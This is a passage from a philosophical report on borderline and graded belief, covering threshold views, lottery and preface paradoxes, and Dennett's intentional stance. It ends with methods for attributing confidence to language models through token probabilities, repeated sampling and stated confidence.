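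The appeal to background information does not fit Ellen well either. She learns nothing when "anarquista" comes to mind, because she already knew the word. If her credences obeyed the laws of probability, her credence in the rule would be practically 0 even when she wasn't thinking of the word. So we have to give her one credence for when such words are on her mind and another for when they aren't. Rowbottom can accept this, but his description of Ellen is then a list of situations with a credence for each, which is close to the detailed description that Schwitzgebel recommends. It seems that no single credence is enough to describe Ellen, as Schwitzgebel says, but that credences can be part of the description, as Rowbottom says.

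Shifting may be the right word in at least one case. Ben reads an email about the closure of a bridge on his route to work, and the next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual. Schwitzgebel concedes in a note that Ben may have had all the right dispositions for a moment after reading the email. If so, Ben shifts between fully believing that the bridge is closed and in-between believing it.

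### Whether beliefs have stereotypes at all

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defend representationalism and think that Schwitzgebel lumps together different kinds of case. On their view, the forgotten name is a problem of access, since the representation is still in the brain but has become harder to retrieve. Antonio has contradictory beliefs, one of which guides him in church and the other in the seminar room. Ben and Juliet each have a conscious belief that competes with a habit or with information that consciousness can't reach. All four people do partly match a stereotype, but saying so doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

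Their larger objection is that most beliefs have no stereotype, because what someone does about a belief depends on what else she believes and wants. Most people who thought that a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates drank it. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may go back to sleep or jump out of bed, depending on whether she has a train to catch. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena disposes most people to do almost nothing, except to say so if someone asks and they want to help. Moore and Botterill suspect that the belief that there is beer in the fridge seems to have a stereotype only because most people in our society treat beer in similar ways. They compare the account to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by various means of transport. In their view, a belief is stored information, and the dispositions are among its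 effects.

Schwitzgebel does not claim that a belief always leads to the same behaviour. His later paper *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* gives the example of someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. She would normally refuse to wear them, but she might put them on to repel an unwanted suitor, and being disposed to do so is part of having the belief. So the stereotype already covers unusual desires, which makes it endless. He accepts this because he thinks ordinary people can recognise new items as they come up. Moore and Botterill can ask how people do this without starting from the content of the belief and working out what someone with certain desires would do. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that the belief consists in the dispositions, but much less of one for the claim that the dispositions are how we tell who has it.

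There are borderline cases of belief whichever side of this dispute is right. Moore and Botterill accept that it can be vague what a person believes even when there are definite facts about the representations in her brain. A representation might affect only one part of her mind, or have an effect only in circumstances that occur once in a lifetime, and they see no need for a rule about how much influence it must have before we say that she believes it.

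### From a borderline belief to a borderline believer

Ellen, Geraldine and Juliet are clearly believers, since each of them matches the stereotypes for many other beliefs. A borderline believer would have to match the stereotype only partly for every proposition. Being unsure of everything would not make someone a borderline believer. A person with a credence of 0.5 in every claim about tomorrow's weather hesitates to assert any of them, but she fully matches the stereotype for believing that tomorrow's weather is uncertain, and she has definite credences.

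Schwitzgebel's original account specifies when a person has a particular belief, assuming that the rest of her mind is already settled. For instance, Joe's disposition to conclude that there is beer in the house is a disposition to form another belief. If all of a system's beliefs were borderline, that other belief would be borderline too, so we could not treat it as settled. Schwitzgebel has since suggested that we could define all the cognitive states together, by their places in a single network that begins and ends in behaviour and conscious experience. We could then ask how well a whole system fits the network.

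A system could fall short of belief in the same way for every proposition. It might say and do everything a believer would but have no conscious experiences, so that it never felt surprised or convinced. Schwitzgebel thinks such a system would be at best an in-between believer, because it would match one important part of every stereotype and lack another. A system could also fall short erratically, acting on a claim in one situation and denying it in the next, with no pattern that anyone could learn. Schwitzgebel remarks that the stereotypes would have little purpose if cases like Ellen's were the norm among people. Calling such an erratic system a borderline believer might be no more useful than saying that it isn't a believer at all.

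Other theories classify these two systems differently. On an interpretationist or purely behavioural theory, the system without experiences is a full believer, and only the erratic one could be borderline. A functionalist would agree, unless they thought experience was part of belief's causal role. On Moore and Botterill's approach, a system might be borderline if it had many representations but each influenced only a small part of what it did. A representationalist who thought storing a representation was enough for belief would disagree, since a system either stores one or doesn't. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask about both internal representations and dispositions to act, which allows for a system that has one without the other.

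Someone could also think that a system without feelings isn't even a borderline case. In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Smithies holds that to believe something is to feel convinced of it, or to be disposed to feel convinced. On this view, a system that can't feel anything has no beliefs, however much it acts like a believer. Schwitzgebel also gives experience a place in belief, but on his account a system without it may still fit enough of the stereotype to be a borderline case.

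Schwitzgebel applies his view to language models in *Superficialism About Belief*. He notes that most scientists think current AI systems are not conscious in any meaningful way, but he expects this consensus to break down and no new one to replace it for a long time. People will still need to talk about what these systems will say and do, so he introduces the term "belief*" for belief without any commitment to consciousness. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often relies on it when it is relevant to something else, rarely denies it or claims not to know, draws the obvious conclusions, and keeps doing all this unless it receives evidence to the contrary.

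Belief* can be borderline too. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed iron as number 26 and cobalt as number 27, and ended by saying cobalt. He thought that the models of that time were too unstable to have beliefs* about such things, though they might believe* that Paris is the capital of France. He expected this to change fast. On his view, a model whose answers become stable enough could be a clear believer*, but unless it is also conscious in the right way, it would be at best an in-between case of a believer in the ordinary sense. He predicts that people will drop the asterisk, and that "believe" will gradually come to mean what "believe*" means now.

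Suppose a researcher is studying a model that behaves just as a believer would, and her credence that it has the right conscious experiences is 0.2. If she accepts Schwitzgebel's view, her credence should be 0.2 that the model is a clear believer and 0.8 that it is a borderline case at best. If she accepts Smithies's view, and counts the feeling of conviction among the right experiences, her credence should be 0.2 that it has beliefs and 0.8 that it has none. If she thinks only behaviour matters, she can be confident that it is a believer whether or not it is conscious.

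## Telling the two scales apart, and where they connect

The researcher who gives 0.2 to the claim that a model has the right experiences knows what her number measures, but someone who meets such a number in an argument about belief often has to work it out. Williamson remarks that the phrase "degree of belief" is unclear and can mean more than one thing. To tell whether a number is a credence or a measure of how far something is a believer, we can ask what the number would be for the opposite claim, whether it describes the subject all the time or only on average, and what would change it. Each of these tests can mislead. They are this report's own, though the facts about credence they use are standard.

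### Negation

If a person's credence in rain is 0.1, her credence that it will stay dry should be 0.9, because credences in a claim and its denial should add up to 1. To see why, suppose one ticket pays £1 if it rains and another pays £1 if it stays dry. Together they pay £1 whatever happens. If she would pay 70p for each, a bookmaker could sell her both for £1.40 and be sure of a 40p profit.

Credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but scores for how far something is a believer need not. If a psychologist could measure the latter, a two-year-old might score 0.3 for having an opinion on whether it will rain tomorrow. The child would also score about 0.3 for having an opinion on whether it will stay dry, since a child who only partly understands one claim only partly understands the other. The two scores add up to 0.6. A stone would score 0 for both. If its 0 for rain were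 a credence, the stone would have to be certain of dry weather.

A number can pass this test without being anyone's credence. The rain program that prints 90% for rain could also print 10% for dry weather, and the two figures would add up because ninety rainy days and ten dry days make a hundred. Passing the test shows that the 90% is a probability of some kind, but not whether the program believes anything.

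Failing the test doesn't show that there is no believer, either. Someone who suspends judgement about whether the number of stars in the galaxy is even or odd has no outright belief in either answer. If we wrote 1 for having an outright belief and 0 for lacking it, she would get two 0s, just like the stone. But she has thought about the question, and her credence in each answer is probably about 0.5.

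Other believers have no exact credence. Someone might pay up to 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if a stranger's cat is more than six years old, sell the ticket for 60p or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Many philosophers would call her credence imprecise and represent it with the range from 0.3 to 0.6. Her range for the denial then runs from 0.4 to 0.7. The lower ends add up to 0.7 and the upper ends to 1.3, so neither pair obeys the rule that credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1.

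Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory in which even an ideal reasoner's degrees of belief in a claim and its denial need not add up to 1. Each degree measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim, and a lack of support for a claim doesn't count as support for its denial. Suppose we were away last night, and a neighbour who has a 0.8 probability of being reliable tells us that it rained. If she is reliable, it rained, and if she isn't, her report isn't evidence either way. Our degree of belief is then 0.8 for rain and 0 for dry weather, with the remaining 0.2 uncommitted. Before she spoke, we had no evidence, so both degrees would have been 0, the same as a stone's, even though we were already believers.

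### Averaging

A coin has landed under a cup, and nobody has looked at it. Clara's credence that it landed heads is 0.5 in every situation. Dan's is 0.95 in half of situations and 0.05 in the rest, although he gets no new evidence about the coin. His average is (0.95 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5, the same as hers.

A ticket pays £1 if the coin landed heads. In one kind of situation Dan will pay up to 95p for it, and in the other he will sell it for as little as 5p. A trader who knows this can sell him the ticket for 95p, wait until his situation changes, and buy it back for 5p. Dan then has no ticket and is 90p poorer, however the coin landed. After ten rounds he has lost £9. Clara would buy and sell the ticket at 50p, so the trader would gain nothing from her.

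Clara's credence is always 0.5, whereas Dan's only averages 0.5 and never has that value at any one time. The average doesn't measure how far Dan is a believer either, since Clara has the same average and a perfectly steady opinion. If anything about Dan's credences bears on whether he is a believer, it is how widely they vary and on how many subjects. If they swung between extremes on every subject, in a pattern that nobody could learn, he would be hard to tell from the erratic system that may be only a borderline believer.

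Someone who changes her mind for good reasons can also lose 90p, by buying a ticket on rain for 95p and selling it for 5p when the sky clears. But a trader who knew no more than she did could not have been sure of this profit when he sold her the ticket, because rain was then very likely. Dan's loss is certain in advance because his credence changes without any evidence.

Most people are a little like Dan. Keefe describes a pessimist who dwells on an unlikely bad outcome and an optimist who refuses to let it bother her. Both recognise the same possibilities, and one person can switch between the two moods, especially when a lot is at stake. If small swings like these meant that a person had no credences, hardly anyone would have any.

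Large swings might not disqualify anyone from being a believer. Rowbottom answered cases like Geraldine's by arguing that credences can vary with the situation, and *How might degrees of belief shift?* (Rowbottom 2016) defends this "shifting view" against later criticisms and describes two possible mechanisms for the shifts. On this reading, Dan has an ordinary credence of 0.95 at some times and 0.05 at others. He is foolish about the coin, which lets the trader profit, but he is as much a believer as Clara. So the test can show that an average isn't a credence, but we need a further argument to show that the person with the average is a lesser believer.

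### Change

Dark clouds can raise a person's credence in rain from 0.1 to 0.7 in a minute without making her any more or less of a believer. The same is true of the rain program when a new pressure reading changes its estimate. To make the program a better candidate for being a believer, someone would have to rebuild it. A functionalist might want it to draw conclusions from its estimate and act on them, and Smithies would want it to be able to feel convinced. Neither change is evidence about the weather, and the program could still print 90% after both.

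A researcher's credence that a system has beliefs changes when she learns more about the system, even if the system stays the same. If engineers then rebuild the system without telling her, the degree to which it is a believer may change while her credence does not.

It is not always easy to tell a change in someone's evidence from a change in their make-up. Alcohol can raise a driver's credence that he will get home safely by changing his brain, without giving him any evidence about his driving. But learning also works by changing the brain, and in a small child the same experiences may both inform her about the world and build the capacities that make her a believer. It helps to consider how many of a person's beliefs a change affects. Seeing dark clouds affects her opinions about rain, picnics and washing lines, whereas a severe brain injury may affect her opinions about everything. Forgetting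 is hard to classify, because it changes what someone believes without giving her evidence, but may affect only one belief.

### The threshold view

Credence and outright belief may be connected more directly. On the threshold view, an outright belief is just a high enough credence. Richard Foley and Scott Sturgeon have defended versions of this view, which explains how people can have both without having two separate sets of opinions. Other philosophers have proposed other relations between credence and belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes the proposals as "subtle, elegant and, unfortunately, incompatible".

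Keefe separates the threshold view from the Lockean thesis, according to which it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to have a credence in it above the threshold. Someone could accept the thesis and still think that belief and credence are different states of mind.

Suppose the threshold for belief is somewhere near 0.9 and is vague, like the cutoff for "tall". Someone with a credence of 0.99 in rain clearly believes it will rain, and someone with a credence of 0.6 clearly doesn't. Someone with a credence of 0.88 is a borderline case. The vagueness is in the word "believes"; her credence may be quite definite, and a bookmaker could measure it. Keefe (2026), in *Vague beliefs and reasoning*, argues that borderline beliefs are pervasive and that recognising them helps us understand how we ought to reason.

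The 0.88 is her credence, not the extent to which she has the belief. If the two were the same, someone with a credence of 0.6 would have 60% of a belief in rain, but on the threshold view that person clearly doesn't have the belief.

Suppose her credence in rain falls slowly from 1 to 0. At first she believes that it will rain. Near 0.9 this becomes borderline, and for a long stretch below that she believes neither that it will rain nor that it will stay dry. When her credence in rain falls to about 0.1, her credence in dry weather is about 0.9, so whether she believes that it will stay dry becomes borderline. Below that, she clearly believes it. She is fully a believer throughout, with a definite opinion about rain even at 0.88.

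The threshold view implies that anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability has at least one outright belief. These laws require a credence of 1 in "either it will rain or it won't", which is above any threshold short of 1. Some philosophers think they can imagine creatures that have credences but never settle on an outright belief. If the threshold view is right, the credences of such creatures would have to violate the laws of probability.

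### Is there a natural place for the threshold?

Critics of the threshold view ask why the threshold should be 0.75 rather than 0.749. Clarke argues that only a credence of 1 avoids this problem, because there is a "qualitative difference" between having no doubt and having some, but not between having a little doubt and having slightly less. Defenders can reply that the threshold is vague, so there is no exact number to explain. Critics can then ask why the vague region should be around 0.9 rather than 0.8.

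Keefe thinks we should put up with this. Few people conclude from the vague boundary of "tall" that nobody is tall, and nobody expects a deep reason for where that boundary lies. The critic's alternative would leave us with almost no beliefs, and most of what we say about one another's beliefs would be false. Keefe finds it hard to see how talk about beliefs could then be so useful.

Clarke tries to avoid this problem by making credence depend on which possibilities a person takes seriously at the time. In an ordinary conversation, someone ignores the possibility that she has misremembered her geography, so her credence that Bern is in Switzerland is 1 and she believes it. When she starts to take that possibility seriously, her credence falls below 1 and she no longer believes it.

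Keefe objects that someone who ignores every far-fetched possibility may still be more confident that London is in England than that Bern is in Switzerland, though on Clarke's account both credences would be 1. The account also implies that someone whose credence that Strasbourg is in France is 1 should regard it as fair to stake everything she owns on that for a payout of £1. Clarke answers that offering her the bet would change the context and lower her credence. Keefe replies that she doesn't regard such a bet as fair even when nobody is offering it. Finally, there is no sharp line between the possibilities a person is ignoring and the ones at the back of her mind, so Clarke's account is vague too, although precision was one of its main attractions.

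Context may also matter by moving the threshold. Suppose someone's credence that the bank is open on Saturday is 0.95. Normally she would say that she believes it. If her friend's life depended on it, she might say only that it probably is. On this version of the threshold view, the higher stakes raise the threshold from about 0.9 to perhaps 0.99, while her credence stays at 0.95. So she can stop counting as believing that the bank is open even though neither her evidence nor anything else in her mind about the bank has changed.

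### Lotteries and books

The best-known objection to the threshold view uses a fair lottery. If there are *n* tickets and one of them will win, the credence that a given ticket will lose should be 1 − 1/*n*. This exceeds any threshold *t* below 1 when *n* is greater than 1/(1 − *t*). Eleven tickets are enough for a threshold of 0.9, and 10,001 are enough for a threshold of 0.9999. So if the lottery is big enough, the threshold view implies that a ticket holder believes her ticket will lose. But Clarke points out that she may not believe this, however big the lottery is. She may keep the ticket and check the result.

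Some defenders of the threshold view reply that the ticket holder does believe her ticket will lose. It sounds natural for her to say, "I think it'll lose, but you never know." Perhaps we hesitate to call this a belief because philosophers tend to use "belief" for something stronger than thinking. Silva's *On Believing and Being Convinced* gives linguistic evidence that English and German distinguish at least three such states. Thinking that something is so is the weakest, being convinced of it is stronger, and being certain is the strongest. The ticket holder might think her ticket will lose without being convinced that it will.

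Silva himself doesn't accept this defence. He holds that someone can be highly confident of a claim without believing it, thinking it or being convinced of it. He keeps the threshold but applies it to another scale, the degree of conviction, which is roughly how strongly someone is disposed to rely on the claim. Someone might have a credence of 0.999 that her lottery ticket will lose, yet be so little disposed to rely on this that she keeps the ticket. If Silva is right, belief has a threshold, but we can't tell from someone's credence alone whether she has passed it.

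A related problem arises when the same credence rests on different kinds of evidence. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, lists merely statistical evidence as one of three pressures on the thesis, along with the lottery and the preface paradox. Suppose 95 of the 100 people at a concert climbed over the fence without paying, and we know nothing else about a man who was there. Our credence that he climbed the fence should be 0.95. It should be about the same in another case, where a witness who we think has a 0.95 chance of being right says she saw him climb it. Many people would say they believed he did it in the second case but not in the first. A simple threshold on credence can't explain the difference. Keefe's more flexible view allows for it, because she thinks "believes" depends on several things besides confidence, just as whether something is a heap depends on how the grains are arranged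 as well as how many there are.

The lottery also shows that a threshold for belief can lead to inconsistent beliefs. With 1,000 tickets and a threshold of 0.9, a ticket holder believes of each ticket that it will lose, since her credence that it will lose is 0.999. She also believes that one of the tickets will win. If it were always rational to believe whatever follows from one's rational beliefs, she could rationally conclude that every ticket will lose, which she knows to be false.

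The same problem arises with books. Keefe describes an author, Annie, who has researched her book carefully and believes every statement in it. Like everyone else, she makes mistakes, so she says in the preface that at least one of the statements is probably false. Suppose the book contains 300 statements, she has a credence of 0.99 in each, and she treats possible errors as independent. Her credence that all of them are true should be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. With a threshold of 0.9 for belief, she believes each statement and also believes that they are not all true.

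Someone who thinks that belief requires a credence of 1 can avoid these results, because on that view Annie doesn't believe most of her own book. Keefe, following Foley, prefers to accept that rational beliefs need not fit together logically. Annie has good reasons for each statement and good reasons to expect a mistake somewhere, so giving up either would be less rational. Keefe concludes that we should be cautious about combining many beliefs into one conclusion, though combining a few does little harm. In Annie's case, the credence that ten statements are all true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, which is still above the threshold. For eleven it is about 0.895, which is below it. A reader who dislikes this answer has a reason to reject the threshold view, but not to think that Annie is less of a believer, even though she might be more consistent if she believed less.

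### Being a believer as a matter of fit

Credences may also be connected to being a believer at all. Ramsey's theorem assumes preferences more orderly than real people have, but some assignment of credences and desires will still predict a real person's choices better than the others. A system's fit is how well the best assignment predicts its behaviour. On some theories, a believer is anything with a good enough fit.

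Daniel Dennett defended the best-known theory of this kind. His *True Believers* (1981) describes two views of belief. On one, whether someone has a certain belief is like whether she has a certain virus, an internal matter of fact that observers can only guess at. On the other, it is like whether she has style, which depends on who is asking. He thinks it is a mistake to choose between them. In his view, belief is perfectly objective, but we can detect it only by testing whether a certain way of predicting behaviour works.

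He calls this method the intentional strategy. We treat a system as a rational agent and work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purposes, and which desires it ought to have. We then predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way.

Reliability and volume both come in degrees, so on a view like this one, being a believer might too. But Moon's point about millionaires applies here. If being a believer just means having enough fit, a system with more fit than another need not be more of a believer. Dennett says that a system his strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", which sounds more like a threshold than a scale. Either way, a system near the boundary would be a borderline case.

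Even if being a believer comes in degrees of fit, that degree is a different number from any credence. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 choices about whether to buy various tickets. The best model of the first system gives it a credence of 0.3 in rain and predicts 990 of its choices. The best model of the second gives it a credence of 0.9 in rain and predicts only 550. Tossing a coin would predict about 500, so the first model gets 98% of the way from chance to perfect prediction, and the second gets 10%. The first system has the lower credence but is a much better candidate for being a believer. If dark clouds then raised the first system's credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.9, a model with the new credence could still predict 99% of its choices.

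The two numbers are independent because a credence is part of the model, while the fit measures the whole model's success. Similarly, the slope of a line drawn through points on a graph doesn't determine how closely the line fits them.

However, a credence means less as the fit gets worse. For the second system, a model with a credence of 0.6 in rain might predict 548 choices, compared with 550 for a model with a credence of 0.9, so there would be little reason to say that the system's credence was 0.9 rather than 0.6. If no model did better than guesswork, no credence would fit better than any other, and the system would have no credence in rain at all. This is one reason a stone's credence in rain is undefined rather than 0.

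Any model that assumes coherence also fits worse when credences are incoherent. A model that gives Dan a single credence of 0.5 in heads predicts that he will always refuse to pay 70p for the ticket, but he pays it half the time. So on this kind of theory, testing whether a language model's probabilities are coherent bears on both whether it is a believer and what its credences are.

### Whether some model fits anything

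A model that gives Dan a credence of 0.95 in some situations and 0.05 in others predicts his choices perfectly. But if we can add credences whenever a simpler model fails, we seem able to fit anything. We could say that a stone wants to stay where it is and is certain that keeping still is the way to do so, and our predictions would never fail. Dennett's own examples strengthen this worry. He says that the intentional strategy works on clams, which keep their shells shut until they are convinced that a danger has passed, on thermostats, which turn off the boiler when they come to believe that the room is warm enough, and on apple trees, which are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. He reports that an electrician, explaining how to protect a water pump, told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best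 path. If all of these count as believers, the theory seems to have told us very little about belief.

Part of the answer is that a model has to predict behaviour that we didn't use to build it. Suppose a coin toss settles each of 200 choices. We can fit all 200 by attributing a separate whim to the coin for each toss, but those whims don't help us predict the next 200 choices, so we would get about half right. But Dan's two credences also predict what he will do with tickets that nobody has offered him yet.

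We are also not free to attribute whatever beliefs and desires we like. Under Dennett's rules, we start by attributing belief in the truths that a system has been in a position to learn and that matter to its interests, along with basic desires for things such as survival, comfort and food. To attribute a false belief or a strange desire, we need to explain specifically how the system came to have it. David Lewis similarly thought that the right interpretation must make sense of a person's actions and make her credences reasonable given her evidence. Nothing like this supports attributing to the stone a desire to stay put. We chose that desire because we already knew that the stone wouldn't move.

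Another problem with the stone and the lightning is that simpler descriptions predict them just as well. Dennett describes two other strategies. With the physical strategy, we predict a thing's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. With the design strategy, we assume that it will work as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for without knowing how it works inside. We can predict the stone with physics, and we can predict the thermostat if we know that it is designed to switch the boiler off at 20°C. So we could measure a system's fit by how much better the best belief-and-desire model predicts it than the best simple rival does. The stone would then score 0 and the thermostat close to 0.

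Someone could object that physics would in principle predict people perfectly too, so people would also score 0. Dennett replies that the physics wouldn't reveal certain patterns. He imagines a Martian who predicts human affairs by tracking particles, and a human who overhears a woman on the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The husband could take any of several roads and stop at any of several shops, and the Martian would have to follow every turn. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that the human's prediction would seem marvellous to anyone who lacked the intentional strategy. In his view, the patterns that we describe in terms of beliefs and desires impose themselves "not quite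 inexorably but with great vigor", and absorb physical disturbances that might as well be random. For example, if a road is closed, the husband will find another one.

This suggests that a single percentage can't measure fit very well. A model that gives a thermostat "beliefs" and "desires" might predict its behavior 99.9% of the time, while the best model of a person might predict only 80% of what she does. But the thermostat model predicts one kind of action in one kind of situation, while the person's covers shopping, arguments, holidays and wine. Dennett's definition requires a believer's behavior to be predictable "voluminously" as well as "reliably", but it doesn't specify how to weigh breadth against accuracy. Anyone who wants to say how far a system is a believer has to decide that. The comparison of the two systems that bought tickets worked only because both faced the same choices.

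Philosophers who reject interpretationism will think that fit is at most evidence that something is a believer. Suppose a disease makes a woman's hand slip, so that half the time she presses a button she doesn't mean to press. A model of her button-pressing would do no better than guesswork, yet she would know exactly what she believed. An interpretationist can reply that her other behaviour, such as complaining about the buttons, fits a model of her beliefs very well. But they can't give this reply about Strawson's weather watchers, who can't act at all. Anyone who is sure that the weather watchers have beliefs will have to conclude that fit is not what makes something a believer.

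## From token probabilities to confidence in a proposition

To measure a system's fit, we have to watch it make many choices. Researchers who want to know how confident a language model is usually use quicker methods. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three. Researchers can read off the probability the model computes for a word such as "True", count how often the model gives the same answer, or ask it how confident it is. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, and they argue that even if models do, these methods may not measure them.

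### Scores and temperature

A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It divides each score by a number *T*, called the temperature, raises e (about 2.718) to the result, and divides that by the total for all the tokens:

*p*(token) = e^(score/*T*) ÷ (the sum of e^(score/*T*) over all tokens)

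Raising e to any power gives a positive number, and a higher score gives a larger one. Dividing each of these numbers by their total gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose the prompt is "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or false?", and the model gives "True" a score of 2 and "False" a score of 1. Counting only those two tokens, the probability of "True" at temperature 1 is e²/(e² + e¹) = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. At temperature 0.5 the scores become 4 and 2, and "True" gets 0.88. At temperature 2 they become 1 and 0.5, and "True" gets 0.62. The probability of "True" approaches 1 as the temperature falls towards 0, and both probabilities approach 0.5 as the temperature rises without limit.

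The person using the model often chooses the temperature. A low temperature makes the text predictable and a high one makes it more varied. The same model scores give a probability of 0.73, 0.88 or 0.62 depending on the temperature, so anyone who takes 0.73 as the model's credence that Fincher directed the film has to explain why it isn't one of the others.

### The probability of "True"

In this method, a researcher gives the model a claim to affirm or deny and reads off the probability of the affirmative token. Because credences are about propositions and tokens are pieces of text, she also needs a rule for converting token probabilities into credences, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. Under the simplest rule, the model's credence in a claim is the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the claim is true.

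A model can agree without saying "Yes". Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" a model gives a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.15 to "Sure" and other words of agreement, 0.15 to "No", 0.05 to other words of denial, 0.12 to "Probably", and 0.03 to irrelevant words such as "Basingstoke". The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes" as the model's credence, which gives 0.50. If we add the probabilities of all the words of agreement, we get 0.65. But the probabilities of the words of denial add up to 0.20, so the model's credences in the claim and its denial would add up to 0.85 instead of 1.

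We could leave out the irrelevant words and divide the probability of agreement by the combined probability of agreement and denial, which gives 0.65/0.85, or 0.76. Keeling and Street object that this also leaves out "Probably", which is relevant because it expresses an attitude towards the claim. They see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably", because the model's uncertainty shows up both in the probability of the word and in what the word means. One model might put nearly all its probability on "Probably", and another 0.75 on "Yes" and 0.25 on "No". A rule that gave both a credence of 0.75 would treat a steady, moderate opinion the same as a mixture of opposite answers.

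A model's probabilities can also depend on how the question is worded. They can differ between "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", even though the two questions mean the same thing. A rule that uses only one wording is arbitrary, and Keeling and Street don't know what a rule that covered every wording would look like.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how large such effects can be, though they looked at the probability of the answer itself rather than of "Yes" or "True". They put questions from four collections to five open models and kept each model's answer fixed while changing the text before it. The answers' average score was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

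Their score for a multi-token answer is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which can be low for reasons other than doubt. After a bare question, a chatbot may be likely to begin a full sentence, such as "The film's director was", so "David" might have a probability of only 0.2 as the first word. If "Fincher" then has a probability of 0.98 after "David", the score is √(0.2 × 0.98), or 0.44. If the prompt asks for a short guess, "David" might get 0.9, which raises the score to 0.94. The model might name Fincher every time in both cases.

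The new context also changed which answers scored highest. A randomly chosen right answer had, on average, a 0.568 chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one after the bare question, and a 0.757 chance after the original prompt. The figure for the models' stated confidence was 0.702, so stated confidence looked better than token probability after the bare question and worse after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt.

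### Asking many times

Researchers can also estimate a model's credence by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers. If it names David Fincher in 95 of 100 independent tries, they infer a credence of about 0.95 in that answer. If it names him 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they infer a credence of about 0.4 in Fincher. This works even if the company that runs the model keeps its token probabilities private. Researchers can also count "Fincher" and "David Fincher" as one answer, though somebody has to decide which answers are the same.

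The number of "True" answers depends on how the software picks tokens. With scores of 2 and 1, a hundred tries will produce "True" about 73 times at temperature 1, 88 times at 0.5 and 62 times at 2. Many programs also leave out unlikely tokens. In top-*p* sampling, the software picks only from the smallest group of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds *p*. If *p* is 0.7, "True" makes up the whole group at temperature 1, so every answer will be "True". These settings can therefore move the share of "True" answers anywhere from about half to all of them without changing the model.

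Keeling and Street suggest that sampling at temperature 1 with *p* = 1 is not an arbitrary choice. Developers typically train a model at temperature 1, so those are the probabilities that training adjusted. Setting *p* = 1 leaves no tokens out, so each token is sampled with the probability the model gives it. This reasoning suits a model trained only to predict text. Companies usually train their models further on people's ratings of the answers, and the probabilities are then no longer just estimates of how text continues.

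They don't think these settings are enough, because avoiding distortion doesn't show that the distribution reflected a credence in the first place. We would still need an account of how a model's credences affect how often it gives each answer, and they know of none. When an answer is one token long, its frequency under these settings approaches the token's probability as the number of tries grows. The method then gives us nothing we couldn't have read off directly, and we still have to explain how to get from tokens to propositions.

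People's credences don't usually show up as variation in their answers. Someone who gives 0.6 to Fincher and 0.4 to Tarantino, and who forgets each time that we have already asked, would name Fincher in all 100 tries because he is always her best guess. A model's uncertainty may show up as variation in its answers, but the way people answer gives us no reason to expect that.

### Asking for a number

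The most direct method is to ask the model "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and take a reply of "75%" to mean a credence of 0.75. But this reply is also a random sample. If a model would write "95%" in six tries out of ten and "70%" in the other four, we can't infer its credence from a single reply. Keeling and Street allow that we could ask a hundred times, and that if nearly all the replies fell between 93% and 97%, it would be plausible to infer a credence of about 0.95. People's reports also vary a little. But this method again relies on counting the model's answers, so the result still depends on the temperature and the sampling method.

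Some models state much the same confidence almost every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The form of the question can also affect this. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that on one set of hard questions, Google's Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of exactly 100 out of 100 more than 98% of the time. When it had to choose from ten labelled levels of confidence instead, its choices varied enough to analyse.

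Stated confidence can also depend on how a proposition is worded. Kim and Kang put an answer in the prompt and had the models supply only the probability. The models stated different confidence for different accepted forms of the same correct answer, and barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) sets out the possibility that a model states its confidence by simply converting the probabilities of its answer tokens into a number. Kumaran's experiment is evidence against this. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing about the choice that would follow. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which would show it to an imaginary user, or to abstain and say "I don't know". Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer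 was right, whereas token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

For the four models that didn't reason before answering, Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the token probabilities. What remained still predicted whether the model would abstain, with a typical score of 0.64 where guessing would score 0.5, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

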